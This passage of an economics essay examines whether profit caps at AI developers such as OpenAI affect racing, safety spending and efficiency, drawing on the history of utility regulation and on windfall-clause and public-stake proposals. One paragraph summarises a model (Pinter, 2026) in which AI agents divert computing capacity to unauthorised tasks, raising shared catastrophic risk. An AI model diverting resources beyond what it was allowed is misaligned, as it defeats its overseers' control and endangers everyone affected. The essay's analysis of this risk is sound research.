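The board's members also had mixed roles. Altman was one of them, and the board voted unanimously for the restructuring. When the deal closed, the Foundation and the company had the same directors except for Zico Kolter, who leads the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. According to Obsolete, three other directors run businesses that are customers of OpenAI or could benefit from its commercial activity. All the directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, but none represented only the nonprofit.

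The two attorneys general were the closest to independent enforcers. They received no shares, and they could have asked a court to stop the deal. Legal experts told Lovely that the law allowed the change only if it would advance the nonprofit's mission. But the attorneys general were elected officials dealing with one of the most important companies in the country. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way. Altman says he told California's attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The final agreement with California includes a commitment to stay.

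The attorneys general used their power mainly to protect the nonprofit's control, and accepted shares in place of the surplus. They may have thought that control over safety mattered more than money, or that a court battle would put OpenAI's funding at risk. Congress made a similar choice in 1933, when it gave up its claim on railroad profits but kept control of railroad rates.

The Foundation could become more independent by selling its entire 26% stake in the company. It would still appoint the directors, because it holds that power through a separate class of stock. It would then have its own money and no financial reason to favor the company's shareholders, which is closer to the position of a utility commission, but there would be no profit cap left for it to enforce.

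## Safety, research and the incentive to race

Altman worried about the incentive for unlimited profit partly because of safety. Lifting the caps moved money from a nonprofit to investors and, if he was right, also gave investors more reason to hurry.

### A smaller prize for winning

The argument assumes that a very large prize makes developers rush, that investors can influence how fast a developer works, that the cap is low enough to remove most of the prize, and that rivals don't take the lead when a capped developer slows down.

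Suppose a developer can release a new model now or spend six months testing it first. Waiting lowers its chance of winning the market by ten percentage points, and a developer that loses still earns $50 billion over its lifetime. Investors receive all profit up to a cap of $250 billion, and a nonprofit receives the rest. The cap is close to the combined limits in OpenAI's 2023 terms. The table shows the average cost of waiting.

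| Winner's lifetime profit | Cost to investors without a cap | Cost to investors with the cap | Cost to the nonprofit with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $15bn | $15bn | None |
| $1,000bn | $95bn | $20bn | $75bn |
| $5,000bn | $495bn | $20bn | $475bn |

If the winner makes $5 trillion, the cap reduces investors' cost of waiting by 96%, but it has no effect if the winner makes $200 billion. The argument that a cap weakens the incentive to race therefore depends on Altman's 2021 assumption that a successful developer would earn far more than its investors could keep.

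However, the cap shifted most of the prize to the nonprofit rather than eliminating it. A board that cared only about the nonprofit's income would have felt almost as much pressure to hurry as ordinary shareholders. The cap made it easier for the board to choose caution, because investors had less to lose from it, but the board still had to value caution more than the nonprofit's income.

A fixed cap also gives investors who expect to reach it one reason to hurry, because they would rather receive the same amount sooner. The 20% yearly increase in Microsoft's cap removed most of that reason, but it also raised the total Microsoft could receive.

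Developers may rush even when they expect only ordinary profits, because they don't bear most of the harm from an accident. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies this problem in a mathematical model of an economy. Companies give AI agents computing capacity, and the agents may divert some of it to unauthorized tasks. The more they divert in total, the more likely a loss that affects everyone. Each investor is too small to affect that likelihood and so ignores it. In the simplest version of the model, investors build too much AI capacity, but in a version with two industries, they can build too little in one of them. Investors would still ignore the risk under a profit cap, because the cap gives them no added reason to count harm to other people.

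### Who sets the pace

Microsoft pressed OpenAI for revenue, which is some evidence that investors pushed it to move faster. But that pressure concerned sales rather than the speed of research, and Microsoft had no vote on either.

OpenAI chose to speed up before it had investors, when it was still a nonprofit that lived on donations. It explained in its 2019 announcement that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". It created the capped company to pay for the computers, and promised to continue its existing research "at increased pace and scale". An ordinary company might have moved faster still, but the capped company was a way to move faster than the nonprofit it replaced.

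Founders and staff may race for fame or to be first, regardless of what they earn. Others may believe that a careless rival will build AGI if they don't, which gives them a moral reason to hurry that limiting their income wouldn't weaken. A cap might even make it easier for these people to race, because investors who are sure of their maximum payout have little reason to restrain them.

### Rivals without a cap

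Suppose four developers are equally likely to build AGI first, and only one of them has a cap. If the capped developer works more slowly and carefully, and its chance falls from 25% to 10%, the chance that an uncapped rival builds AGI first rises from 75% to 90%.

Slowing down could still help if the capped developer is far ahead, since rivals trying to catch up might feel less pressure. It helps less when several companies are close together, which is how Altman described the industry when he explained why OpenAI was dropping its caps. In Pinter's model, people are better off if all investors cut capacity slightly together. One company cutting back alone would barely change the risk.

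A cap low enough to make investors patient may also make it hard for the developer to raise money. A shortage of money would also slow the developer, but this would mostly help its rivals.

OpenAI's promise to merge with another developer to avoid a dangerous race was a more direct safeguard. The cap made this promise a little easier to keep, because capped investors would give up billions in a merger, while uncapped investors might give up trillions. But any company could ask its investors to sign the same agreement without capping their returns.

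The argument that a cap would slow the race is therefore weak if only one of many developers has one. It would be stronger if every leading developer had a cap, or if the capped developer had a long lead and a board that wanted to use that lead for safety.

### When a cap improves the product

Even if a cap doesn't slow anyone down, the extra spending it encourages may be useful. Utility economists have asked a similar question about service quality, such as how often the power fails.

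In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analyzed a monopoly that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. The company focuses on the customers who are close to leaving, because they limit what it can charge. The price doesn't reflect how much its other customers value quality.

Suppose an electricity company has a million customers who all pay the same price, and each brings in $300 a year above cost. Preventing most power cuts would cost $10 a year per customer. This is worth $30 a year to 900,000 customers but only $5 to the other 100,000, who would leave if the price rose by more than that. The improvement is worth $27.5 million a year in total and costs $10 million, yet the company won't make it. Charging $5 more wouldn't cover the cost, and charging $30 more would earn an extra $18 million from the customers who stay but lose $30 million from those who leave.

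A price cap makes this worse, because the company can't charge more for better service. A cap on the return on capital may help, because any new equipment that prevents power cuts enters the rate base. Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation may have "attractive features" when a company can vary the quality of its service. If a regulator sets quality directly instead, it has to know how much that quality is worth to the average customer.

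In the model in *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988), a cap on returns raises quality if better products need more capital and lowers it if they need less. *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety* (Besanko, 1988) shows that under plausible conditions some customers get higher quality than is worth its cost. Customers as a whole still gain, and so does society if the allowed return is close to what an unregulated monopoly would earn. The result is therefore more reassuring for a loose cap than for a tight one.

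For example, trimming trees keeps branches from falling on power lines and causing outages, but Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* points out that utilities earn a profit on capital investments and none on trimming. A utility that wants a higher profit would rather prevent outages with new equipment, even where trimming would be cheaper.

### Telephone service under price caps

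Evidence from American telephone service, where states adopted price caps in the 1990s, is mixed on whether such caps discourage quality. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) examines service from 1991 to 2002 under price caps and under plans that let companies share higher earnings with customers. Both are forms of incentive regulation, which lets a company keep at least part of what it saves. Companies under these plans installed new lines faster, had fewer reports of trouble and had more satisfied customers. But they took longer to fix reported problems and missed more installation appointments.

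Abel (2000) reviewed earlier studies and also found mixed results for quality, along with lower prices, higher productivity and more modern networks. Companies generally responded more strongly to pure price caps than to plans with earnings sharing.

This pattern may occur because new equipment saves money and breaks down less, while fast repairs mainly require more staff. A company that keeps its savings would then improve the kinds of quality that lower its costs and neglect the kinds that raise them.

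### Cleaner coal plants

The best evidence that a cap on returns can encourage useful investment comes from coal plants. In the early 2000s, a federal program required large polluters in 19 eastern states to reduce their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. A plant could install pollution controls or buy permits to cover its emissions. Twelve of the states had passed laws to deregulate their electricity markets, and the other seven had decided not to. *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie, 2010) found that deregulated plants were less likely to choose capital-intensive controls than regulated or publicly owned plants.

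Fowlie's 2005 draft of the study covers 588 of the program's 702 coal-fired generating units and estimates the cost of each possible control at each one. The most effective control, which removes up to 90% of a unit's nitrogen oxides, cost about $71 per kilowatt of capacity at deregulated units and $73 at regulated ones. Another method, which removes up to 35%, cost $16 to $19. The two groups of units were also similar in size and age, but regulated utilities installed the most effective control on a larger share of their capacity.

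Fowlie estimated how much the capital cost of this control affected whether plants installed it. In one model, a 1% increase in the cost lowered the chance of installation by about 6% at regulated plants and 11% at deregulated ones. In a simpler model, the figures were 0.7% and 1.5%. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but in both models deregulated plants were about twice as sensitive to cost.

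The Averch–Johnson effect may not explain this. In the first model, regulated plants were also only half as sensitive to running costs, so their owners may have worried less about expenses of every kind because customers would pay. Many deregulated companies also had poor credit ratings, which made it harder to borrow for a project that could cost more than $50 million per unit.

The extra equipment had limited public benefit because the program capped the total emissions of all plants, so when one plant cut its pollution further, others could use the permits it no longer needed. As a result, a larger share of the permitted pollution came from states with worse air. Fowlie cites an estimate that moving 11 tons of emissions a day from North Carolina to Maryland for ten days could cause about one death. The most effective control removed an average of 12 tons a day from a single unit. Regulated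 utilities had bought cleaner equipment where they could charge customers for it, which was often not where it would have saved the most lives.

### Nuclear safety without a profit cap

AI developers worry more about accidents than about smog, and the best evidence on accidents is less favorable to profit caps. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) studied about half of America's commercial reactors, which utilities had sold to independent companies, and compared them with the reactors the utilities kept, before and after the sales. Safety improved at the sold reactors, though some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it to earn more.

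In a summary of the study, Hausman reports fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. But the reactors were also producing more electricity, which one might have expected to cause more accidents.

Hausman's explanation is that accidents became more expensive for the owners, who now bore the cost of the shutdowns that followed.

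Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller improvement. The improvement was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in a comment. The studies found that the sales did not make reactors measurably less safe, but it is unclear whether the sales made them safer.

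Better management may also not require private profit. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a study in which unplanned outages fell by 25% after Indian states moved their coal plants into independent companies that remained publicly owned.

None of this measures the risk of a catastrophe, which is the main concern with both reactors and advanced AI. Hausman also stresses that the owners' incentives depend on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without such a regulator, an owner may save money by taking risks, because limited liability means it would not pay for most of the damage from a major accident. An AI developer is in a similar position if it can keep selling an unsafe model. It loses money only if customers leave, a court awards damages or a government steps in.

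### Bell Labs

The best-known example of valuable research under a profit cap is Bell Laboratories, which AT&T and its manufacturer, Western Electric, set up in 1925. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and the silicon solar cell in 1954. At Bell Labs, Claude Shannon developed information theory, the mathematics behind digital communication, and other researchers later created the Unix operating system.

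Telephone customers paid for most of this work, excluding military contracts. AT&T funded basic research from the percentage fee it charged its local telephone companies. Western Electric paid to develop specific products and recovered the money through the price of its equipment. The local companies counted the fee as a running cost and added the equipment to their rate bases.

This made research almost free for AT&T's owners. If local companies with $10 billion in annual revenue paid 1% of it for research, the laboratory would receive $100 million a year, and a customer with a $10 monthly bill would contribute 10 cents a month. Cutting the research would have lowered the bill without raising the allowed profit. A commission could object to the fee, as Missouri's did, but most of the benefits of research were years away, so it was hard to judge whether the spending was excessive.

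The arrangement depended on AT&T's monopoly. A competitor without a laboratory could have charged customers 1% less. AT&T was also so large that it could use almost any improvement in telephone technology across most of the country, with little risk that a rival would use the same improvement to take its customers. When AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984, it also lost the fee.

AT&T also faced two requirements that a profit cap alone would not have imposed. According to the 1980 article *Rate-of-Return Regulation*, the Federal Communications Commission set AT&T's allowed return and had to certify that new investments served the public. The 1956 antitrust settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents, most of them free of charge, so other companies could build on its research.

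An AI developer with competitors can't add the cost of a laboratory to everyone's bill. It has to fund long-term research from the same money as its next product, and customers can leave if that product falls behind. A capped developer could support something like Bell Labs only if it had a large and lasting lead. Its nonprofit would then pay for the laboratory by giving up part of its surplus.

### Safety or capability

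Bell Labs worked mainly on making the telephone network better and cheaper, and few people thought its success might be dangerous. Research at an AI developer can make a model safer or more powerful, and a more powerful model may also be riskier.

In 2019, OpenAI divided its staff into three main areas: capabilities (what its AI systems could do), safety and policy. Its profit cap favored none of them. Once investors expected to receive their maximum, managers could have doubled the safety staff or the capabilities staff without changing what investors received. The managers' own ambitions, however, might have favored capabilities.

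The two kinds of research are also sometimes hard to separate. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in many situations, but also more useful and easier to sell.

A utility-style cap on the return on capital would be less neutral. This kind of cap helped reduce pollution at coal plants because the cleanest option needed the most capital. An AI developer's biggest capital expense is chips, so the cap would favor work that needs a lot of computing. That includes some safety research, but also training larger models. The cap would not favor safety researchers who look for dangerous behavior by hand, because their salaries, like those of a utility's tree trimmers, would add nothing to the rate base.

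Pinter's model suggests that the balance between spending on verification and spending on computing capacity matters more than the total. In the model, companies can pay for verification, which makes their AI agents less likely to divert computing power. If all companies spend more on verification without changing their computing capacity, people are not necessarily better off, because wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. A small coordinated shift of money from capacity to verification can make people better off, but a profit cap does nothing to bring about that shift.

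OpenAI's board could fund extra safety research. The nonprofit would have paid for it out of its own surplus, and its mission gave it a reason to do this. Whether a cap leads to safer AI therefore depends heavily on who controls the spending.

### Safety that customers pay for

A weaker profit motive might also reduce safety spending, because customers pay for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the developer's.

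The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each agency over a fee. A safer model saves the agencies money, so the developer can charge more for it. The agencies can also do their own safety training before they compete for travelers.

The developer may invest too little because it collects only part of what its work is worth to the agencies. When it charges a subscription and the agencies also do some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply:

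Developer's investment ÷ the amount best for the industry = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ (phi) is the share of the gain that the developer can win by bargaining, and ρ (rho), which lies between zero and one, measures how well the developer's safety training carries over to the agencies' work. If both are 0.5, the developer invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. It invests even less if it charges by use instead of by subscription.

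Tsoy doesn't consider profit caps, but the model can show what one might do. Suppose $1 billion of safety work would let the developer charge $1.5 billion more. Without a cap, investors gain $500 million. If a cap means they expect to keep only 39 cents of each dollar of profit, as in an earlier example, they gain $195 million. They still want the work done, because the cap reduces their share of the cost and their share of the added revenue equally.

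The result changes if the cost and the gain come at different levels of profit. The next table assumes that the developer is equally likely to end up far above the cap or below it, and that investors receive all profit below the cap. The $1 billion cost is certain, but the work brings in an extra $3 billion in only one of the two cases.

| When the safety work pays off | Average gain without a cap | Average gain with a cap |
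|---|---|---|
| Only if profit is far above the cap | $0.5bn | −$0.5bn |
| Only if profit is below the cap | $0.5bn | $1.0bn |

Investors with capped returns would oppose safety work that mainly helps a very successful developer sell even more. They would be keener than ordinary shareholders on safety work that protects a struggling developer from a costly failure. They would judge capabilities research the same way, so their preference would be for avoiding losses rather than for safety itself.

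Under a binding cap, managers may put less effort into safety and into cutting costs, although a developer with an unreliable model would lose customers.

Tsoy's model covers errors that companies can reduce with more training data and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives correct advice, but it has little reason to pay more for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. A cap can't do much to reduce spending on that protection, because customers weren't paying for it.

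## Rules that weaken the distortions

Regulators have spent about 150 years looking for rules that let a capped company's owners keep part of each dollar it saves, or that stop them from earning more just by buying equipment. Each rule has drawbacks, and several would work differently at an AI developer.

### The gas sliding scale

In the 1860s, Parliament began to offer British gas companies a sliding scale, which was more flexible than the fixed 10% dividend limit. Each company had a standard price for gas. If it charged less, it could pay a higher dividend, and if it charged more, it had to pay a lower one. Suppose the standard price is 40 pence and each penny off allows another quarter of a percentage point of dividend. A company that cuts its price to 36 pence can then raise its dividend from 10% to 11%.

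*Technical Efficiency under Alternative Regulatory Regimes* (Hammond, Johnes and Robinson, 2000) traces the rule to an 1867 Act for Great Grimsby. The rule spread after 1875 at the suggestion of George Livesey, a leading gas engineer, and by 1900 it covered two-thirds of all gas sold, according to the company history *British Gas plc*.

The rule's main weakness was that the standard price did not follow the companies' costs. Prices were falling across the economy when the scale began, so shareholders almost certainly collected higher dividends without any gain in efficiency. Costs rose sharply during the First World War, and the scale cut dividends at companies that had done nothing wrong. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, describes a committee's proposal to help companies whose dividends had fallen by half. The government suspended the scale in 1918 and restored it two years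 later.

In 1920, London's South Metropolitan Gas Company introduced a variant, the basic price system, which set a minimum dividend of 5% and shared savings with employees. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a company with a basic price of 11 pence per therm that sells 80 million therms at 8 pence. Its customers pay £1 million less than they would at the basic price. The company may pay out up to a third of that amount, half to shareholders and half to employees.

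Hammond and colleagues compared the efficiency of 117 private gas companies in 1937, measuring how much coal, labor and other inputs each used relative to the best performers. Efficiency averaged 94% under the basic price system, 83% under the sliding scale and 79% for companies with only a maximum price. But the basic-price companies were about six times as large as the sliding-scale ones, and companies may have ended up under a particular system because of how well they already performed. The sliding scale also had a smaller proportion of fully efficient companies than the maximum price did, so the evidence in its favor is weak.

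A nonprofit could copy the sliding scale by letting investors' caps rise as the price of AI falls. However, better chips and methods lower that price every year across the whole industry. Like the gas shareholders, investors would collect a reward for progress their own company may not have made.

### Inflation minus X

When the British government prepared to sell British Telecom (BT) in the early 1980s, officials proposed limiting its rate of return. The economist Stephen Littlechild, whom a minister had asked for advice, proposed limiting its prices instead, as Littlechild (2024) recalls in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*. The usual formula is:

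Next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

X is the yearly improvement the regulator expects. If a service costs £100, inflation is 4% and X is 3%, the company may charge £101 next year. It keeps the extra £1 if it holds its cost per customer steady, while a £1 rise in that cost would leave its profit unchanged.

Neither new equipment nor higher expenses raise the permitted price, so this rule weakens both over-investment and cost padding. But X is hard to choose. The Treasury wanted 3% to 5% for BT, and perhaps as much as 7.5%, while BT wanted at most 1%. They took about 15 months to settle on 3%.

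The regulator also has to reset the price every few years, usually by examining costs, the rate base and the allowed return. British companies therefore made their largest savings soon after a reset and fewer as the next one approached, according to *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (Joskow 2014). Ofgem, the British energy regulator, responded by promising that companies could keep any saving for five years, whenever they made it.

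High profits make such promises hard to keep. In the mid-1990s, when Littlechild was the electricity regulator, newspapers called for his resignation because he had let local network companies earn too much. He reopened his review and tightened the caps. He now thinks he was attempting incentive regulation "in the face of an overwhelming media demand for rate-of-return regulation".

Results were good once the caps were tight enough. A 2001 study by Domah and Pollitt, which Joskow cites, found that the productivity of Britain's local electricity companies rose significantly between 1990 and 2000. The first caps let prices rise by an average of 2.5 percentage points more than inflation, and costs fell sharply only after 1995. The national transmission company's cost of balancing supply and demand rose from about $75 million a year to almost $400 million in the three years before it had an incentive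 scheme, then fell to about $25 million by 1999–2000. But the companies were also newly private, and in a later article Joskow writes that nobody knows how much of the improvement came from regulation.

Littlechild and his colleague Michael Beesley originally saw a price cap as a stopgap until competition arrived. AI developers already compete, and their products change so quickly that a regulator would struggle to tell whether a new model with a higher price was more expensive after accounting for its quality. A price cap would make more sense if one developer became a monopoly, but it would still produce no surplus for a nonprofit.

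### Profit sharing and menus

Regulators can also split savings between owners and customers. Joskow describes the general rule as:

Revenue = a + (1 − b) × actual cost

The regulator sets the fixed payment, a, and the owners keep a share b of each dollar saved. If b is 40% and a is $40 million, a company that spends $100 million breaks even. If it cuts its spending to $90 million, it receives $94 million and keeps $4 million. The share b is 100% under a pure price cap and zero under full reimbursement.

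New York requires utilities to share excess earnings with customers, and Hawaii also has customers share in shortfalls. In economic models, some sharing generally works better than a pure price cap because the regulator never knows exactly how low a utility's costs could go. The usual objection is that profits are hard to measure, so sharing them invites disputes over accounts.

Many sharing plans also limit the total gain or loss. Joskow points out that these limits probably weaken incentives near the point where they take effect, because beyond it the company either has its costs reimbursed again or renegotiates the plan. A lifetime cap causes the same problem.

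Choosing b is difficult because companies know their own costs better than the regulator does. Laffont and Tirole, who built the effort model, showed that the regulator can do better by offering a menu of contracts. A company that can operate cheaply will choose a low allowance and a large share of the savings, while a company with high costs will prefer a higher allowance and a smaller share.

In 2004, Ofgem offered local electricity networks a menu like this for their planned investment over the next five years. The table shows three of the nine options for a network that Ofgem's consultants thought needed to invest £100 million.

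| Company's forecast | Allowance | Share of savings kept | Fixed payment | Gain if it spends £100m | Gain if it spends £140m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | £105m | 40% | £2.5m | £4.5m | −£11.5m |
| £120m | £110m | 30% | £0.6m | £3.6m | −£8.4m |
| £140m | £115m | 20% | −£2.4m | £0.6m | −£7.4m |

Under a menu of contracts, a company that expects to spend £100 million gains most by forecasting that amount, and one that expects to spend £140 million loses least by doing the same with its own figure. In exchange for honest forecasts, customers let low-cost companies keep some extra profit. Such menus are rare, and Joskow knew of only two, both British.

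OpenAI's nonprofit could have offered managers a similar choice of computing budgets, with larger bonuses for those who accepted a tight one. The board would have needed a reasonable independent estimate of computing costs to set the options. Engineers can estimate the cost of replacing an electrical transformer much more accurately than the cost of training a model that nobody has built before.

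### One allowance for capital and running costs

Ofgem's 2004 menu covered only capital spending, so companies still had reasons to prefer one kind of spending to the other. AEMC's *Total expenditure frameworks* (2017), from the Australian commission that makes energy market rules, explains that some British networks wanted a larger rate base, perhaps because their allowed return exceeded their cost of capital. Ofgem also examined running costs more strictly than investments. Companies could respond by relabeling expenses or building things they could have avoided.

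Ofgem now gives each network company a single allowance for operating and capital spending. The company keeps the same share of any saving on either, and a preset part of its total spending enters the rate base whether the money went to repair crews or new cables.

A combined allowance could change the decision of the AI developer in the earlier example, which could halve its $10 billion of chips by paying for more engineering. Under an ordinary return cap, its owners would lose $250 million a year if it did. The switch would also save a net $600 million a year on chips and salaries, and if the combined allowance let the owners keep half of that, their $300 million gain would outweigh the loss.

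The regulator still has to set the allowance correctly. The consultancy CEPA (2018) found that Ofgem had based gas networks' allowances on an expensive way of replacing old iron pipes, although the safety regulator had since given the networks more freedom in how to do the work. They earned extra returns as a result. Ofgem has kept the system anyway and approved £43.3 billion of spending under it for the latest period, according to Oxera (2025).

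### An allowed return equal to the cost of capital

Another remedy keeps rate-of-return regulation but removes the excess profit. *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (Ellis, 2025) recommends that American states require by law that the allowed return equal the cost of capital, and that they standardize the methods for estimating that cost.

The returns on equity that commissions authorized in early 2023 averaged 9.6%. Ellis compares them with 34 investment firms' forecasts for the American stock market, which averaged 6.7% and went no higher than 8.3%. Utilities are safer than most companies, so their shareholders should require a lower return than the market average. Ellis thinks one reason commissions allow too much is that some experts estimate the required return from what other commissions have allowed. Four firms supplied more than 90% of the utilities' expert testimony on returns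 in the cases Ellis counted.

Ellis estimates that excess returns cost customers about $50 billion a year, compared with the $7 billion that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found. One reason for the difference is that Ellis calculates the excess from share prices and assumes that investors expect no growth in profits. Assuming growth of 2.5% a year, the middle of the range Ellis considers realistic, would lower the estimate by about a quarter. The paper comes from a group that campaigns against monopolies, but most of the evidence supports its basic claim that allowed returns are too high.

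Lower returns would certainly reduce bills and probably reduce over-investment. They would not stop cost padding, because a utility would still recover its expenses. A regulator who set the return slightly too low would also discourage necessary investment.

At a developer with lifetime caps, the equivalent is the lowest multiple that investors will accept.

### Hard caps, stakes and windfall clauses

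A developer can also share its profits with the public without limiting what investors receive. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise, well before they earn extremely large profits, to give away part of them. The promised share depends on how a company's yearly profit compares with the world's total economic output:

- Up to 0.1% of world output, it gives nothing.
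- From 0.1% to 1%, it gives 1% of the profit in that range.
- From 1% to 10%, it gives 20%.
- Above 10%, it gives 50%.

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

The next table compares this clause with three other designs, ignoring taxes. It assumes that the developer earns its profit evenly over ten years and that world output stays at $120 trillion, roughly its present level. The hard cap lets investors and employees keep the first $272 billion. The 26% stake matches the one OpenAI's nonprofit accepted in 2025. Under the rising share, the public receives half of lifetime profit between $250 billion and $2 trillion, and 80% of anything above that.

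| Profit over ten years | Public receives: hard cap | 26% stake | Rising share | Windfall clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | Nothing | $52bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1,000bn | $728bn | $260bn | $375bn | Nothing |
| $5,000bn | $4,728bn | $1,300bn | $3,275bn | $38bn |
| $20,000bn | $19,728bn | $5,200bn | $15,275bn | $1,708bn |

The designs also differ in how much private owners keep if the company earns or saves one more dollar.

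| Profit over ten years | Owners keep: hard cap | 26% stake | Rising share | Windfall clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $1.00 | $0.74 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $1,000bn | Nothing | $0.74 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| $5,000bn | Nothing | $0.74 | $0.20 | $0.99 |
| $20,000bn | Nothing | $0.74 | $0.20 | $0.80 |

Even a small share of the savings preserves much of the incentive to save. In the effort model, managers who keep 74 cents of each dollar saved produce 93% of the possible net gain, and those who keep 20 cents still produce 36%. A public share that rises with profit can give the public most of a very large profit without removing the owners' reason to control costs.

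The stake has a different advantage, which is that it pays something even if the company is only moderately successful. But it also takes more from investors in the outcomes they consider most likely, which could make it harder to raise money. The windfall clause has almost no effect on investors until profits are enormous, so a company can sign it at little cost, but it would also bring in far less than the other designs.

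### Objections to the windfall clause

Some critics would rather have governments tax these profits and let voters decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better overall, but they answer that a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could go to people in other countries, whom a national tax would probably not help. The clause could also excuse a company whose combined taxes and donations became too high. *Democratising AI* (2023), which surveys ways to share the technology's benefits, notes the worry that taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories earned monopoly profits.

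Evasion is a more serious problem. A company could reduce its reported profit by overpaying a supplier with the same owners, or it could split into smaller companies. With the same figure for world output, a company earning $2 trillion in a year would owe about $171 billion, but two companies earning $1 trillion each would owe less than $18 billion in total. A good contract would treat businesses with common owners as one company. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that careful drafting and monitoring can solve only part of the problem, and that a clause cannot stop a company from deliberately breaking its word.

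A third objection is that directors may not give away so much of their shareholders' money. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that American courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could expect when they promised it. If a company had a 1% chance of reaching the profits in their 2060 example, they estimate the promise would have cost it about $650 million in 2019, though their stated assumptions give about $1 billion. They compare the clause to stock options, which cost a company little when it grants them but may later be worth billions.

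The clause may also do little to slow a race between developers. In the mathematical model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), companies that sign compete for a smaller prize, but the pledge reduces winners' and losers' profits in the same proportion, so the smaller prize alone does not change how they compete.

### Rules for suppliers, totals and consent

Each of these designs needs protection against investors getting around the cap. An investor that sells computing to the developer can take extra profit by overcharging, so the developer should seek bids from several suppliers, and directors with no ties to the investor should choose among them. The agreement could also count any overcharge toward the investor's cap. If an investor with a $92 billion cap charged $100 billion for computing that other suppliers would provide for $90 billion, the extra $10 billion would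 lower its cap to $82 billion. An investor sure of reaching the cap would then gain nothing by overcharging. This works only if there is a market price for comparison, which is a good reason not to promise one supplier all of the business.

A developer could also set its cap as one fixed sum for all investors. OpenAI's total went up whenever it sold new capped stakes. With a fixed total of $272 billion, each new stake would leave less for existing investors, so they would oppose raising money the company did not need. They might also oppose raising money it did need. A fixed sum also loses value while investors wait to be paid.

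The developer could solve the second problem by increasing the unpaid part each year at the return investors require, so that investors would neither gain nor lose by waiting. If that return is 10%, a $92 billion claim would grow to about $148 billion after five years, instead of the $229 billion under Microsoft's 20% increases.

Finally, changing the cap should require consent from someone outside the company. A state attorney general could do this, but attorneys general have many other concerns, and in 2025 they accepted the exchange of OpenAI's cap for shares. Charities due to receive the surplus would have a stronger reason to refuse, and the railroad recapture clause had no such group to defend it.

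An outside veto could also block a change that the company needs to survive. The agreement could reduce this risk by allowing the change if an independent valuer finds that the recipients would get at least as much as they gave up.

### A public stake in AI companies

In 2026 OpenAI proposed giving the public a share of AI profits through the government. Its April policy paper called for a Public Wealth Fund, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the U.S. government 5% of its equity. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion (The American Bazaar, *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO*, 2026), or about $125 per American.

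Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute a 5% stake to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. He raised the idea with President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, among others, according to *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. Google and Meta would be giving up part of their large advertising businesses as well as part of their AI work. The plan would probably need approval from Congress, and the talks were at an early stage.

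A 5% stake would leave other owners 95 cents of each additional dollar of profit, so it would hardly weaken their reason to control costs. It would also raise much less for the public than OpenAI's old cap if profits were very large. On a lifetime profit of $5 trillion, the public would receive $250 billion, compared with about $4.7 trillion under the hard cap in the table.

The greater concern is the government's conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Only weeks earlier, the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's nonprofit had a similar conflict. An independent fund with nonvoting shares would reduce the government's conflict, but officials would still know that a strict decision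 could lower the dividend.

### Regulating AI as a utility

Some legal scholars have suggested regulating leading AI companies as public utilities. Requiring a developer only to serve all customers on fair terms would not reward it for buying more equipment. But if a commission also set prices based on costs and an allowed return, chips and data centers would become the rate base, and the developer would have the incentive to over-invest that OpenAI's lifetime cap avoided.

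Reviewing investments in chips would be harder than reviewing a power line, which may last for decades. If chips last five years, a commission that reviewed a purchase two years later would be judging equipment that had already lost 40% of its book value. It would also have to decide whether customers should pay for chips that a better design had made obsolete.

A commission would also need enough staff to use any of the better rules. Hawaii's 68-person commission adopted one of the most complete incentive plans in the United States, but it was able to draw on other states' experience with similar networks. An AI commission would have no such examples. If it could not keep up, it might fall back on reimbursing whatever the developer spent. Joskow cites critics who found that Alabama Power, whose rates adjusted to its costs each year, had gone 30 years without a formal contested rate hearing.
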